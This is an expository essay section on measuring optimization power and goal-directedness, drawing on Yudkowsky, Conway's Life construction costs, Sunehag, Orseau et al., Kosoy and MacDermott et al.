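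The same reasoning explains an example from *Measuring Optimization Power* about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky points out that its programmers only had to build it once, but the program has to solve a new problem in each game. If every win against a strong player has an improbability of b bits under random play, a hundred wins have an improbability of 100b bits. But the construction cost of all hundred wins together is at most the construction cost of Deep Blue plus the cost of supplying the opponents' moves. If we instead calculate the cost of each win as though nobody had yet built a chess computer, and then add up the results, we count the cost of Deep Blue a hundred times.

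Yudkowsky also observes that people give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never find them. A person judging a solution this way is estimating its conditional cost, given that a human mind already exists. In the comments, he mentions a program that plays provably correct checkers, and objects that if an easy procedure meant no optimization, checkers would now require none. Writing the program reduced the conditional cost of a perfect game to almost nothing, but it did not change the cost of getting one from scratch, in a world with neither the program nor its programmers.

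### General and single-purpose machines

A machine can greatly reduce the construction cost of one target without being general. To compare a universal constructor with a machine that can build only one thing, suppose each seed takes 50 bits per glider and the recorded recipes for 22-cell still lifes use the fewest gliders possible. The still life with the 123-glider recipe then has a construction cost of 6,150 bits, while the average recipe uses 16.3 gliders, or about 815 bits.

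A single-purpose machine could be a group of stationary objects that releases the right burst of gliders when one more glider hits it. The presence of that group lowers the construction cost of the 6,150-bit still life to 50 bits, but does not lower the cost of the others. By the inequality above, the group must have a construction cost of about 6,100 bits or more.

With either of two kinds of universal constructor, about 20 bits would be enough to specify any of the 672,172 still lifes. One kind stores a library of all the recipes, and the other contains a computer that searches for a recipe when it needs one. The table leaves out the fixed number of bits needed to address each machine. The last column is based on about a thousand steps for an ordinary recipe and, for the library machine, 850 steps per bit read, the rate of Chapman and Greene's constructor.

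| Already on the grid | Price of the machine | Price of the expensive still life | Average price | Average price plus log₂ of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6,150 | 815 | about 825 |
| Machine for the expensive still life | at least about 6,100 | 50 | 815 | about 825 |
| Constructor with a library | about 550 million | 20 | 20 | about 60 |
| Constructor that searches | unknown | 20 | 20 | up to about 850 |

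No machine could do much better than 20 bits on average. By the same counting argument as for seeds, at least 61% of the 22-cell still lifes must need 18 bits or more, whatever machine is present. A single-purpose machine lets one target be built with very few bits, while a general one brings a great many targets close to this limit.

The library has to build about 690,000 still lifes to make up for its own construction cost, slightly more than one for each recipe it holds. If the searching machine's construction cost were a million bits, it would need to build only about 1,260. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure on which the searching machine scores higher, for much the same reason. The measure is a system's independent outputs divided by the length of the program and data needed to specify the system. Outputs count as independent if having one does little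 to shorten the description of another. This ratio grows without limit for an algorithm and goes to zero for a lookup table.

The last column reverses that preference. Searching for an 815-bit recipe can add about 815 bits for time, which cancels the saving. The library needs about 5 × 10¹¹ steps to read its recipes, which adds only 39 bits. A ratio of outputs to program length has no term for running time, so a machine can score well on it even if its answers would take too long to be usable.

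Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives the closest published treatment of conditional cost, although it deals with computing work rather than gliders. A system starts in some state and receives a task, together with an input of at most λ symbols, such as a hint. Its least work is the smallest amount of computation with which it can reach a required level of performance. Suppose the task is to find one particular string of n bits, by a procedure that tests every string beginning with the bits in the hint. A hint of λ bits then leaves

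2^(n−λ) tests,

so each further bit halves the work. If we set λ slightly above the length of the shortest description of a successful answer, the least work is a version of Bennett's logical depth. It differs in that the system may begin with useful information already stored and that more than one answer may be acceptable.

Sunehag calls stored information "work-reducing" if it lowers the minimum work needed for a target while everything else stays the same. The work needed to get a system into such a useful state is its acquisition depth, which corresponds to the price of the machine. For example, chess endgame tables, which list the result of every position with only a few pieces left, take a great deal of computation to produce and very little to consult. Hashlife, the algorithm that skips over repetitive stretches of Life, stores blocks of cells together with what they turn into, so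 it computes each block only once.

A result that takes a lot of computation to produce may save a lot of later work or almost none. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time under a smooth force. The agents took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of words. A paper posted the next day used the theorem to prove a further result, so the theorem had already saved some later work. Sunehag argues that the value of such a proof to mathematicians depends on whether it gives them methods they can reuse, which we can't learn from the amount of computation behind it.

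### Agency as the shorter description

Conditional cost requires someone to specify the target and which cells make up the machine. Several definitions of agency instead try to infer the goal from behaviour, using description length.

Yudkowsky counts a preference only if stating it shortens the overall description of events. This rule is also a test for when to treat something as having goals. The description must be shorter even after it includes the existence of a mind, its preferences and its power, and it must be shorter than any purely mechanical description. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to does not shorten the description. Describing a system by its goals is useful when we can predict where it will end up but not the steps it will take. Yudkowsky accepts that this depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict a person from the parts of the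 brain without mentioning goals.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns a similar idea into a calculation. It describes a "device" by how it responds to its inputs and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. A falling stone is a device, because a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally easy to state. The neural network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is easier to describe as an agent, because its goal is just to win, while describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers.

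Given a record of what a system did, let M_d be the average probability of its actions over all device descriptions, with each description weighted by its prior probability. Let M_g be the same for agents. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices choose each move from the last move and whatever is in front of them. The agents head for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. These are the lengths of the records under the two kinds of description, converted to bits:

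| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| Makes 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The shorter description is more probable. For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 9.9 bits makes "agent" about 940 times as likely as "device". The triangle that changes balloons looks like an agent only if agents are allowed to switch goals. Otherwise, the agent description takes 132.9 bits and the triangle looks like a device. A hundred random moves in four directions take 200 bits to write down, and neither kind of description can shorten that.

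The devices in this experiment were simple tables. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty if a device can be any program. One such program is a planner that takes a goal and works out the best actions, so a device description never has to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner, however complicated the behaviour is. They suggest penalizing programs that take a long time to run. But this would penalize devices for planning time without penalizing agents for it, so almost anything might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of an agent's goal twice, which is hard to justify except as a way to offset this bias.

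Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, compares the goal with the simplest behaviour that would achieve it equally well. Let π be a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a utility function U and a prior ζ (a set of beliefs about the environment) such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility satisfies

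K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that favours simple environments, and the D term measures how contrived ζ is relative to ζ₀. So g is the length in bits of the shortest policy that does as well as π, minus the length of the description of the goal and the beliefs. If the goal and beliefs are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and shorter programs treated as more likely. The formula uses the simplest policy that does as well as π, just as seed cost uses the lowest-cost seed, so needless complexity in π doesn't increase g.

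Subtracting K(U) prevents a policy from getting a high g just because the goal was chosen to fit it. Any behaviour is perfect for an agent whose only goal is that exact behaviour, but stating that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so g is close to zero.

However, if we measure only program length, good chess play scores low, because a short program that searches every possible line of play does at least as well as Deep Blue, although it would never finish in practice. Kosoy's other version therefore replaces K with a measure that also includes computing time and memory. It counts the computation needed to produce the policy separately from the computation needed to use it. In the Deep Blue example, these correspond to the programmers' one-time work and the work done in each game.

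### Scoring prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure only how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how complex the goal is to describe. Given a utility function, they find the most random policy that achieves each level of success a policy could reach. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the actual behaviour than a uniformly random guess.

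In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also chooses the cheese with probability 0.8, so the score, in natural logarithms, is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

That is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal its actions can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable, since neither result is likely to be an accident, though they mention that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

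This is a sensible measure of how clearly a goal shows in behaviour, but it has little to do with difficulty. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a thermostat that correctly switches the heating on or off a thousand times can score up to 1,000 bits, while someone who makes one brilliant choice between two options can score at most 1. Using the measure also requires knowing which variables are decisions, and in Life nobody has marked them.

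*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability. It first tests how well a model does the parts of a task, such as measuring the heights of blocks. It then compares the model's performance on the whole task, such as building a tower of a given height, with what full use of those abilities would achieve. Random performance scores 0 and full use scores 1, so a weak model that fully uses its abilities can score 1 on a task it fails to solve perfectly. An eater would presumably score 1 too, since it cannot hold back. This kind of measure helps show whether a system is trying, but by design it does not measure how much the system can do.

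*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) discusses a definition of agency that, unlike those based on short descriptions, requires the description length of an agent's history to grow in proportion to time, so that nobody can compute what the agent will do. No finite pattern on an otherwise empty Life grid could qualify, even one that simulated a human brain, because the description length of its history grows only as fast as the logarithm of time. The definition would also count a device that moved at random by tossing coins as an agent. A short description isn't enough for agency either, since a policy that always takes the same action has one.

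*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every score reflects how well some formal model fits the system. A glider gun illustrates the difficulty because it is robust for three different goals: having a glider in one quarter of the grid, having a glider anywhere, and producing more gliders than any given number.

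Construction cost helps a little with this choice. A single glider would meet either of the first two goals, so most of the gun is wasted on them. An endless supply of gliders requires something like a gun. We might therefore attribute to a machine the goal for which it is least wasteful. But no machine is wasteful if its goal is to be exactly what it is, so we would also have to penalize goals by how much it takes to describe them, as Kosoy does.
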